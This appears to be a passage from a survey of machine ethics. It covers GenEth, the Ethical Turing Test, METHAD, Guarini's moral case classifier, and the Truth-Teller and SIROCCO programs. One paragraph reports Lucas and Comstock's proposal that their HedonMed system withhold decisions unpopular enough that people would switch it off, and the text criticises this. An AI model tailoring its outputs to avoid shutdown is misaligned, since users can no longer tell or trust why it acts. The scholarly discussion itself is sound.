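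The larger change is how the program handles contradictions. Suppose two cases have the same scores but the ethicist gives them opposite answers. No rule based on those scores can give both answers, so MedEthEx would have failed on such a pair. GenEth detects the contradiction and uses it to improve the description of the cases. A mislabelled case could also cause the contradiction, but if both answers are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores leave out. Either one case has a relevant feature that the other lacks, or both share a feature to different degrees and the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

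This would have helped with MedEthEx's chemotherapy case, in which the team counted the same few months of life twice. If an ethicist had entered those months in GenEth only as a modest benefit, the case would have contradicted the case of the man with a virus. The ethicist would then have had to state whether a longer life is a separate feature or just a larger benefit.

### Two driving cases

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The ethicist names three features for the first two cases: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. All three are things to maximize, and the scores below are in that order.

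| Case | Take control | Do not take control | Right answer | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, +1 | Do not take control | 0, 0, +2 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | +1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, +1 | Take control | 0, +2, −2 |

After the first case, each differential can range from −2 to 2. The program starts with the minimums (−2, −2, −2), which make every action count as preferable to every other. These minimums cover the positive example (0, 0, 2), but also the negative one, (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative example, so the first principle is that an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

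The second case breaks this rule in two ways. The rule does not cover the right action, taking control, which has an autonomy differential of −2, but it does cover the wrong action, which has a differential of +2. GenEth starts again from the most general principle and ends with two clauses. An action is now preferable if its differential for staying in lane is at least 1, or if its differentials for staying in lane and for autonomy are both at least −1. The first clause covers the drifting driver, and the second covers the driver who avoids the object.

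If the ethicist had forgotten to mention staying in lane, both cases would have scored (1, −1) for taking control and (1, 1) for leaving the driver alone, but the right answers would have been opposite. GenEth would have detected the contradiction, and the ethicist would have had to think about why drifting is different from swerving on purpose.

Four more cases followed. One, about a driver speeding to a hospital, added two features, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Another, about a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, required wider scales. The program learned five clauses from all six cases. Three make an action preferable if it does better by at least 1 on any one of staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm. The other two combine conditions. Informally, the car should keep to its lane, avoid collisions and injuries,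 and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

These clauses contradict each other in a situation the car could easily meet. Suppose a person steps into the road, the driver does not react, and the car could take control and swerve into an empty lane. Taking control is preferable under one clause because it does better on preventing harm, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under another because it does better on staying in lane. MedEthEx's clauses contradicted each other only outside the dilemma they came from, but this contradiction falls within the dilemma GenEth was learning about.

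Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover every situation a driving system might meet, and they expected further cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could easily repair this gap by entering the pedestrian as a seventh case, since the program would then have to add a condition about harm to the clause on staying in lane. GenEth's help system also suggests what kinds of case to try next. Still, an ethicist might not notice that anything was missing if the six cases and five clauses all seemed sensible.

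### Extracting principles from preferences

More recently, researchers have used language models to extract written principles from much larger sets of judgments. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of texts and a record of which text in each pair people preferred. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a language model gives feedback according to them. The inverse method is to look for principles that would explain existing feedback.

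A language model first proposes possible reasons for the recorded preferences, for example that people chose the more concise answer. The method then groups similar proposals, tests how well each one predicts the preferences, and keeps the best as a short list. To check the list, the researchers gave it to a language model and measured how many of the original preferences the model could reproduce.

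GenEth also turns comparisons into a principle that people can read, but the principle must cover every training case, and the ethicist has to explain any contradiction. A method for large sets of preferences has to tolerate contradictions because some of the many people who supplied the data disagreed. Its principles are also in ordinary English, so how they apply depends partly on the model that reads them, whereas anyone can check GenEth's thresholds by subtraction. With both methods, as with MedEthEx, more than one principle can fit the same judgments, so reproducing people's choices doesn't establish that the principle is their reason for making them.

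### From the moral Turing test to the Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing suggested judging whether a machine was intelligent by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in their comparative moral Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the judge does not pick its actions significantly more often than the person's. The test doesn't require a definition of ethical behaviour, and the machine doesn't have to explain its actions.

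Allen, Varner and Zinser noticed that because people often behave badly, a machine could pass their test and still fall well short of what its users would want. The Andersons agreed, and proposed comparing the machine's answers with what a trained ethicist would recommend. They also wanted to compare the principles behind the answers, but the test they eventually ran compared only the answers.

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles in an "Ethical Turing Test" of 28 multiple-choice questions on four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered the questions, and the Andersons counted how often each one agreed with the principles.

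| Ethicist | Answers agreeing with GenEth, out of 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 28 | 100% |
| Second | 25 | 89% |
| Third | 25 | 89% |
| Fourth | 24 | 86% |
| Fifth | 21 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |

The 88% agreement figure includes the answers of the ethicist who taught the program. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which the program was bound to give its teacher's answer. The Andersons did not report separate scores for new questions, so the 88% does not measure how well GenEth handles unfamiliar cases.

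The 85% is also hard to interpret because the project's ethicist agreed with the program on every question, so the other four were in effect comparing their answers with their colleague's. The test therefore shows that four ethicists mostly agreed with a fifth, which is useful evidence about the consensus that the MedEthEx team had only assumed. It adds little evidence about the program beyond the fact that the program matched its teacher on the 11 or so new questions.

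Anderson and Anderson emphasized that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system in all 28 dilemmas. The ethicists were unanimous in 17 dilemmas and divided in the other 11, which contained all 17 dissenting answers. Because a majority always agreed with the system, no dilemma had more than two dissenters, so six must have had two and five must have had one. In the six with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists were split evenly, and the system had a majority only because the project's ethicist was on the panel.

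The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment, the dilemma on which the Andersons had trained MedEthEx. They replied that a machine was less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. They also thought that wording the questions more clearly would raise the scores. Both may be true, but the result weakens the assumption behind MedEthEx's training answers.

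### Later comparisons with ethicists

METHAD, an adviser for clinical ethics, had a more informative test. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) describes how it works. Like MedEthEx, it uses Beauchamp and Childress's principles and learns from cases that people have already judged, but it covers many kinds of treatment decision. Its builders left out the principle of justice because countries disagree about how to distribute health care.

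METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map instead of logical clauses. The map is a small network in which every node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the principle of autonomy. Nodes influence one another through weighted links until their values settle, and the final node gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). The program finds the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, combines the sets whose recommendations come closest to the human answers, and repeats this with occasional random changes.

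The team had 69 cases, mostly from textbooks and collections in medical ethics. Where the source gave no answer, the team's own ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with different divisions. METHAD agreed with the human answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The Ethical Turing Test could not show such a gap because its results combined old and new questions.

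METHAD's most revealing mistake involved competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its recommendation for treating them was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Most of its training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy with a recommendation to treat, and it had not learned that a patient's refusal can override any such gain. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx learned the same point from a single example, the man who refused an antibiotic.

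Meier and Hein wrote that committee decisions are not morally objective, and that they wanted the program to reproduce what such committees typically recommend. Agreement with ethicists is therefore a good measure of the program's success.

Language models have since made it practical to run something close to the original comparative test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them who wrote each one. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. The participants were then asked to identify the computer's evaluations and did better than chance, possibly because those evaluations seemed better.

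*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In this study members of the public judged both sources, whereas in the Andersons' test ethicists set the standard that the machine had to match. The ratings show that a model can write advice that people find as convincing as a philosopher's, but not that it gives the answers philosophers would give.

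### What agreement among ethicists is worth

The Andersons argued for treating ethicists' consensus as the standard. They rejected the view that moral judgments are merely relative to a society or an individual, and pointed out that ethicists agree about many particular cases even where they disagree about theories. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) repeated the claim that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The Andersons also distrusted untrained intuition, writing in Philosophy Now that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them rationalize their self-interest.

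The Andersons wanted machines not to make decisions on which ethicists disagree, but they added that GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists differ about which features matter, how far those features are present or how much weight they have. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. Their reply applies directly to EthEl, because the obvious way for it to avoid a decision is to call the overseer, and whether to call the overseer is the decision it has to make.

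Lucas and Comstock objected that the Andersons had begged the question against utilitarianism. The Andersons preferred several prima facie duties to a single principle partly because this approach allows for needed exceptions, but a utilitarian does not accept that the exceptions are needed. If maximizing welfare sometimes conflicts with our intuitions, the intuitions may be wrong. Using intuitions as a program's right answers rules out that possibility in advance.

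They proposed a rival, HedonMed, with only one duty: to bring about a satisfactory level of expected welfare. It would respect a patient's autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, they would also give it everyday moral rules to use when it lacked the time or information to calculate. At first it would mostly give the same answers as EthEl. As its information improved, its answers might differ, and in rare cases it would override a fully autonomous refusal, which EthEl's principle never allows.

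The objection succeeds against the Andersons' argument for duties. A panel of ethicists can't answer it either, because a utilitarian could accept that all five shared an intuition and still think it mistaken. But HedonMed also depends on expert opinion. Lucas and Comstock would set its first values from the same expert intuitions, and asked where else anyone could begin. They also wrote that its answers must be acceptable to medical professionals, or people would stop using it. It should even withhold any decision so unpopular that people would switch it off, they wrote. Its users then could not tell whether it had calculated that an action was best or only that they would tolerate it.

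Hooker and Kim's general doubts about intuition also applied to MedEthEx, and they tried to do without intuition. They thought that relying on it defeated part of the purpose of machine ethics. People want self-driving cars, in their view, because human error causes accidents, so if moral intuitions are also unreliable, machines should not inherit them. The comparison is weak, because the errors that cause crashes are mostly lapses of attention, not mistaken moral views.

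In that case a patient refuses a medicine that would only make her more comfortable. The Andersons answered that the robot should not notify the overseer, because the small benefit does not justify going against her autonomy. Hooker and Kim denied that notifying would violate her autonomy. On their account, you violate someone's autonomy only if you interfere with something she has coherent reasons for doing. The patient may not want the overseer to find out, but notifying the overseer does not stop her from doing anything. If it led to a loss of privileges she planned to use, it might violate her autonomy, unless she had given informed consent to the arrangement beforehand. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the Andersons' answer and found only the two philosophers' expert opinion.

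This is a fair criticism of a method that records verdicts without the reasons for them. An ethicist who scores notification as a violation of autonomy may be wrong about what autonomy is, and neither EthEl nor GenEth could detect the error. But Hooker and Kim's definition also has odd results. If the robot told the patient's neighbours about her medicines, that would not violate her autonomy either, so long as it left her free to act as she planned. Hooker and Kim could condemn the disclosure on other grounds, but many people would doubt the definition because of their intuition about this case. Hooker and Kim's theory avoids using intuitions as training data, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge the theory without them.

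Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, questioned the ethicists' authority more than their accuracy. She doubted that there are clear criteria for who is an expert in ethics, given how much reasonable people disagree. She also argued that a moral decision has to be justified to the people it affects. In elder care, these are the patients, their relatives and their carers, and asking them is the most direct way to find out what matters to them.

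Misselhorn anticipated the objection that old people may be poor judges of their own interests. An old person who feels useless, for example, may believe that he does not deserve treatment. She thought researchers should discuss such views with people in interviews and focus groups rather than hand the decision to experts. Her proposed robot would then learn from its own user. It would present situations in which values conflict, such as how soon to intervene when someone has not moved for a while, and build a profile of how the user ranks health, autonomy and privacy. It would keep adjusting the profile as the user commented on its decisions.

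Misselhorn's criticism that three principles are too few applies to EthEl but much less to GenEth. She objected that they leave out privacy and dignity and don't separate physical health from mental well-being, but an ethicist could add all of these to GenEth as features. Her other criticism, that every patient gets the same balance of duties, applies to both systems. Two people can have the same illness and medicine, but one may welcome a call to the doctor that the other would resent. If Misselhorn is right that the robot should treat them differently, a panel of ethicists cannot supply a single correct answer for the robot to match, and a high score on the Ethical Turing Test could count against it.

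## Guarini's neural network for judging moral cases without rules

MedEthEx and GenEth used individual cases to learn principles that people could read. Some philosophers, however, doubt that good moral judgment needs principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think that moral principles are the best way to understand morality, and particularists deny this.

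Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a neural network to explore whether anyone could learn to judge moral cases without principles. He explained in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how humans reason about ethics, which was a different aim from the Andersons'.

### Dancy's suggestion

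Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known particularists, holds that the same feature can count in favour of one action and against another. Enjoyment is usually a reason for doing something, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. Dancy rejects even principles like Ross's duties, which can override one another but each always count in the same direction. He still thinks that moral questions have right answers, and that people can find them by attending to the situation in front of them.

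Critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong if this were true. People learn from a limited number of examples and then judge situations they have never met, so the critics argued that the examples must have something in common that a principle could state. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith described how a verdict changes as facts come in. Someone condemns a broken promise, approves of it on learning that it saved a life, and condemns it again on learning that it cost many more lives. Because the verdict follows the facts so closely, it seems to follow a pattern.

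Dancy had tried to answer this charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He argued that even if people acquire moral concepts from similar examples, the similarities need not be ones that only a generalist can accept. He also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works. A network learns by adjusting numbers according to a mathematical procedure, and nobody has to give it a moral rule.

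The philosopher Paul Churchland later argued in *Rules* that no biological creature could search a mass of moral rules for the relevant ones and apply them in the time it has to act. He looked to neural models for another account of how people store moral knowledge.

### How a case enters the network

Guarini called his network the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Each description names the agent, the action and the other person, and usually adds one or more motives or consequences. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini described a version with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Each phrase has its own vector, a list of numbers that represents it.

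The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Suppose the case is that Jill kills Jack in self-defence. The vector for Jill goes in first, and the hidden units compute 24 values from it. The network copies these values to the context units. When the vector for "kills" goes in, the hidden units combine it with the stored values, so their new state depends on both phrases. The same thing happens with "Jack" and "in self-defence". Engineers call this design a simple recurrent network, and at each step *t* it computes

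*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁) and *y*ₜ = *g*(*v* · *h*ₜ).

In these equations, *x*ₜ is the current phrase, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state of the hidden units and *y*ₜ is the output. Training adjusts the weights *W*, *U* and *v*. The functions *f* and *g* keep the values within a fixed range. The target output is 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is impermissible.

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, gave three sample cases:

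| Case | Target output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved | 1 |

Guarini tried two ways of training. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the teacher must also supply a target verdict for each incomplete stage of the case. In the last example, the network would learn a verdict on killing in self-defence before it received the part about lives saved. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that straight training could not train.

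### What the network learned

The 2006 version learned from 22 cases and classified 38 more. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, called it relatively good at this but gave no percentage. He also described a likely error, which was that the network might judge men and women differently unless the training cases had Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. If only Jack ever killed for money, the network could learn to associate Jack with wrongdoing. MedEthEx could not make this mistake because its input did not include a patient's sex.

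Guarini trained a later version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Many of them came from a debate about abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a case in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist. His admirers have kidnapped you because he needs your kidneys to survive. Thomson compared this to a pregnancy that results from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself from the violinist, abortion is also permissible in such a pregnancy.

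Guarini trained the network on the verdicts of someone who accepts the first claim and rejects the second, under which allowing a person to die to escape an imposed burden was permissible but killing a person for the same reason was not. He used four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 test cases as he intended. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every training case included a motive or a consequence.

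These results show that the network could extend a pattern of verdicts to new combinations of familiar phrases, but not that the verdicts were right. Guarini took no position on abortion. The phrases also supplied some of the moral judgment, since a description such as "out of revenge" or "freedom from an imposed burden" already identifies what a person would consider morally important, much as the duty scores did for MedEthEx.

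### Why revising a judgment is harder

People also change their moral judgments by comparing cases, and Thomson's argument depends on this. Someone who would disconnect the violinist but opposes abortion after rape may come to see the two cases as similar, the important difference being that abortion kills, whereas disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die. Guarini was interested in such contrast cases, which differ in a single feature. If the person decides that the difference cannot justify opposite verdicts, one verdict has to change, which Guarini called reclassification.

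Guarini concluded in 2006 that a network might be able to classify nontrivial cases without principles, but that reclassification was "more problematic". According to Wallach, the network was unsuited to reclassification because it could not deduce a principle or give reasons for its verdicts.

The difficulty arises partly because the network processes one case at a time. It doesn't use its verdict on the violinist case when it judges the abortion case, and no unit detects a conflict between the two. Guarini could have changed the label on the abortion case and retrained the network, but then he would have done the revising himself.

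A check for contradictions wouldn't solve this. GenEth detected a contradiction when two cases had the same scores but opposite answers. Contrast cases have different descriptions, so opposite verdicts on them are logically consistent. Guarini pointed out that a person becomes incoherent only if they accept that the cases are alike in the ways that matter but still treat them differently without giving a reason.

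To find out whether the cases are alike in those ways, the person has to identify the difference between killing and allowing to die and ask how much it matters. Guarini thought this step required principles, because at least some human reflection seems to involve consulting explicit rules. He thought machines would need this ability too, because building a machine that can never question the cases it first learned from assumes that its designer made no moral or technical mistakes.

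The principles he had in mind allow exceptions. A contributory standard states only that a feature counts for or against an action, not how strongly, and other features can outweigh it. Read this way, "Killing is wrong" is close to one of Ross's prima facie duties.

Guarini supported the idea with three cases about people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in its only exit. To escape, they must kill him in one case, gravely wound him in another, and only ask him to push a little harder in the last. Even if all three actions are permissible, the killing resembles the wounding much more than it resembles the request, and nobody would defend the killing by pointing out that the request was harmless. The obvious explanation is that killing and wounding still count against an action even when saving everyone outweighs them.

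Finding the relevant difference may not settle which verdict to change. Thomson reasoned from the violinist to abortion, but an opponent of abortion could reason the other way and conclude that nobody may disconnect the violinist. Guarini thought where to start depends partly on which case the people arguing already agree on.

People also revise their judgments when they learn a new concept. Someone may know that rape and slavery are both wrong but see no further similarity until they learn to think about autonomy. Guarini admitted that his network had no good way to make this kind of revision. He could add autonomy to the case descriptions and retrain the network on all the relevant cases, but a person's view often changes suddenly, without revisiting every old case.

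### The particularist reply

A particularist can accept that people revise their judgments by comparing cases but deny that they need principles to do it. On this view, someone can compare the violinist and the pregnancy, decide that the difference between killing and allowing to die is unimportant in this pair, and draw no conclusion about any other pair. Alhambra (2023) defended a position of this kind in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, arguing that an analogy compares two particular arguments and works without a universal principle covering both. For example, "you never agreed to this" might support "you may leave" in the same way in both of Thomson's cases.

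This reply is effective against anyone who thinks every analogy hides an exceptionless rule, but Guarini had rejected that view. He claimed that people need weaker, contributory standards.

Dancy also answers the weaker claim. He allows that a feature can have a default direction. Killing, for example, normally counts against an action, and when it doesn't, there has to be an explanation. People can carry default directions over from old cases to new ones, but Dancy denies that anyone can turn them into standards.

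Guarini agreed that learning requires at least this much. If features had no general tendencies, a learner could only store each case with its verdict and would have nothing to apply to a new case. But he objected to Dancy's way of identifying defaults. By Dancy's test, a feature that works in its default direction should need no explanation. Yet when Guarini told colleagues that killing still counts against the action in the cave, they often asked him why.

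By this stage Guarini's position is quite close to Dancy's. Guarini accepts that circumstances can cancel a reason. For instance, if you cannot keep a promise, having made it does not count against breaking it. The two disagree about whether people can list such exceptions. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini called a standard surveyable if its length and complexity are limited, and he later explained that a surveyable list is one short enough to use in practical reasoning. He thinks many moral standards may pass this test, while Dancy thinks no such list is available. Guarini's small network cannot settle the disagreement, because its cases contain only a handful of features.

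The violinist case raises a separate problem for particularists because it is imaginary. If a feature's importance depends on its context, its importance in an invented story may not carry over to a real pregnancy. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, accepted this restriction but argued that particularists can still learn from such cases. He based his account on the philosopher John Dewey's analysis of imagination because he thought Dancy's explanation was underdeveloped.

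A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a more practical objection that some critics have made. Even if particularism is true, ordinary people might behave better if they followed principles. Dancy answered that morality is not a device that people set up for a purpose. That answer may work for people, but it doesn't help someone designing a medical robot, because a robot is a device built for a purpose. Its builders could accept particularism and still give it principles so that they can predict and check what it does.

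### Reasons inside the network

Guarini later examined the hidden units to see how the network had organized its cases. After a whole case has been entered, each of the 24 hidden units holds a number, and together these numbers define a point in 24-dimensional space. He plotted all 326 training and test cases this way. To make the result readable, he used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the points vary most.

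The direction of greatest variation separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents consistently moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way. Guarini concluded that the network contained implicit contributory standards. Nobody had given it these standards or any information about which cases were similar, and it could not state the standards, so an outside observer had to find them in its weights.

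In one training case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini trained the network to classify this as impermissible, and it did. But the case's hidden-unit activations were closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones.

Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group of points is spread. For a point *x* and a group with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *S*, the distance is

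*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A point 4 units from the mean is at distance 1 if it lies in the first direction and distance 4 if it lies in the second.

Guarini explained that the network weighs features twice. The weights leading into the hidden units let Jill's reasons outweigh the killing, so the case lies near the permissible ones. The weights leading to the output then reverse this, so the killing outweighs her reasons. Guarini thought something similar might happen in people who oppose abortion after rape but feel the force of Thomson's argument. They may sense a similarity before they can describe it, then revise their verdict when they reflect on it. He distinguished these implicit reasons from the explicit ones that people state and argue about. A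 second system with access to the hidden units could in principle detect the mismatch and reconsider the verdict, but Guarini only proposed such a system.

The mismatch is weaker evidence than it first appears. Because Mahalanobis distance adjusts for a group's spread, a case can count as closer to the permissible group partly because that group is more varied. Guarini wrote that another measure might give different results. The choice of training cases also matters. He attributed the position of Jill's case to the many training cases that shared its features, many of which he had labelled permissible.

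Guarini also used the network to argue against a strong form of particularism that treats killing to escape a burden as one indivisible reason. He replaced "kills" with a meaningless vector, giving the case "Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified it as permissible. Since it classified killing alone as impermissible, the two features seem to have opposite effects on the verdict. The regular movement of cases in the hidden space supports this reading.

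But the task may have made this outcome likely. Suppose killing scores −4, saving innocent lives +5, and revenge or making money −2. Freedom from a burden, from being bedridden and from invasion of privacy score +1 each, and everything else scores 0. If a positive total means "permissible", these fixed weights reproduce the verdicts on the three sample cases, on killing alone, on the case with the meaningless vector, on both kinds of violinist case and on Jill's. W.D., the Andersons' program of weighted duties, could have given the same answers. No feature in these examples counts for an act in one case and against it in another, as enjoyment does when the person enjoying himself is a torturer.

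A recurrent network can learn this kind of reversal, because its hidden units let the effect of one phrase depend on the phrases before it. To test Dancy's suggestion properly, someone would have to train a network on cases in which features do change direction and then check whether it judged new cases correctly.

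## Finding precedents and counting public opinion

Guarini labelled his network's cases himself, and the Andersons relied on their own ethicist and a book on medical decisions. Other researchers looked for moral judgments that people had already written down. Bruce McLaren, then at the University of Pittsburgh, used the published decisions of a professional ethics board, while Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University wanted to use the whole Japanese web.

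### Comparing two dilemmas about honesty

McLaren's first program, Truth-Teller, compares two situations in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, took inspiration from medical ethicists who had revived casuistry. One of them, Carson Strong, advised people with a moral problem to find, for each possible action, a clear case in which that action would be right, and then see which of these cases most resembled their own. Truth-Teller carries out only the comparison, so a person has to choose the cases and draw the conclusion.

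Truth-Teller can't read a story, so its user enters a symbolic description of who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, how these people are related, and what reasons support each action. The program has about 80 types of relationship and groups all reasons under fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old and must decide whether to ignore it.

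Truth-Teller first aligns the two cases by pairing similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These are different reasons, but both come under fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

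The program then labels each reason by how much is at stake, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, and whether the reason is altruistic and backed by a principle. A reason is stronger than its counterpart if more is at stake, or if it ranks higher on at least one of the other four labels and lower on none. Fairness is a stronger reason for Victor because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach. If one reason involved more trust and the other were more altruistic, with the same amount at stake, neither would be stronger. The program therefore doesn't need a measure of how much trust counts relative to altruism, whereas W.D. used weights to make comparisons of this kind.

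Finally, Truth-Teller selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning and turns them into English. Its text on Victor and Terry includes arguments that each has the stronger case for honesty: Victor because of his duty to his client, and Terry because he would set an example to children, would lose little by speaking up, and has only principled and altruistic reasons for doing so.

The last of these arguments is odd because it makes Victor's case for honesty look weaker when he has an extra reason to be honest. His reasons for telling the truth are less pure than Terry's only because honesty might also earn him some goodwill. If the user deleted that reason, Victor's remaining reasons would all be principled and altruistic, and Terry would lose the advantage. These labels describe motives, which matter when we judge a person, but they are a poor guide to whether the client should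 be told.

The program handles some pairs of cases quite differently. When it compared Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for his next victim's address, it began with the fact that a life was at stake in only one case. It concluded that the two cases were difficult to compare and did not argue about who had the better reason to tell the truth.

Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as if they were short answers by undergraduates. In the first experiment, they graded 20 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases, mixed with two comparisons written by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics. The graders knew that some texts came from a computer but not which ones. In the second experiment, they gave one set of grades to a group of five texts, each comparing Victor's case with a different case.

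| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher on every measure than the weaker of the two human texts. But McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison, and that the human and program texts did not cover the same pairs of cases. One of the graders was Strong, so the panel was not entirely detached. Several graders complained that Truth-Teller's texts included no "what if" questions, and some doubted its more abstract matches between reasons, such as treating professional status and money as the same kind of reason because both are benefits.

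### Retrieving an ethics board's decisions

Truth-Teller's users had to supply both cases. McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, takes one new case and searches for old ones that might help. Its material came from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board publishes opinions on cases, explaining each decision by citing provisions of the society's code and often its own earlier cases.

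A provision such as the duty to put public safety first is too abstract for a computer to apply by deduction. It doesn't specify how likely a danger must be, or what an engineer should do when a client forbids him to mention it. In their 2000 paper *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, McLaren and Ashley proposed that the board's opinions gradually supply these details. Each opinion connects the provision to particular facts, and together these connections define it by example. McLaren and Ashley called this operationalizing the provision.

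In an example that McLaren used in 2006, tenants sued the owner of their building over its many defects. The owner's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect it, and the engineer found structural faults that endangered the tenants but were not part of their lawsuit. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential, and he did. The board held that his silence was unethical.

The user enters such a case as a chronological list of events, using a restricted vocabulary of event types, and marks the event whose ethics are in question, in this case the engineer's silence. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to help different people describe cases consistently, which matters because the program can only find similarities that the descriptions contain.

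The search has two stages. The first looks for stored cases that share many types of event with the new case, ignoring the order of events. This is quick but crude, because it could confuse an engineer whose client dismissed him for reporting a danger with one who reported the danger only after his dismissal. The second stage takes the best candidates and tries to match their people and events with those of the new case, taking order into account.

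SIROCCO then uses the connections the board made in the matching cases to suggest provisions and precedents. For the engineer, the provisions include those on public safety and client confidentiality. The program can also suggest that one provision may override another and refer the user to an earlier case in which the board resolved the same conflict.

McLaren and Ashley tested whether the board's explanations helped. SIROCCO predicted the relevant provisions and cases more accurately than methods that lacked the connections between principles and facts. In *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, Ashley (2004) took this as evidence for a theory long held in ethics and law, that principles guide decisions about cases and those decisions give the principles their meaning. The result shows at least that the explanations contained information about relevance that the facts of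 the cases did not. SIROCCO still did worse than the board.

The result also matters for programs like MedEthEx, which learned from verdicts without the reasons for them. An engineering board's opinion includes its reasons, and SIROCCO could make some use of them.

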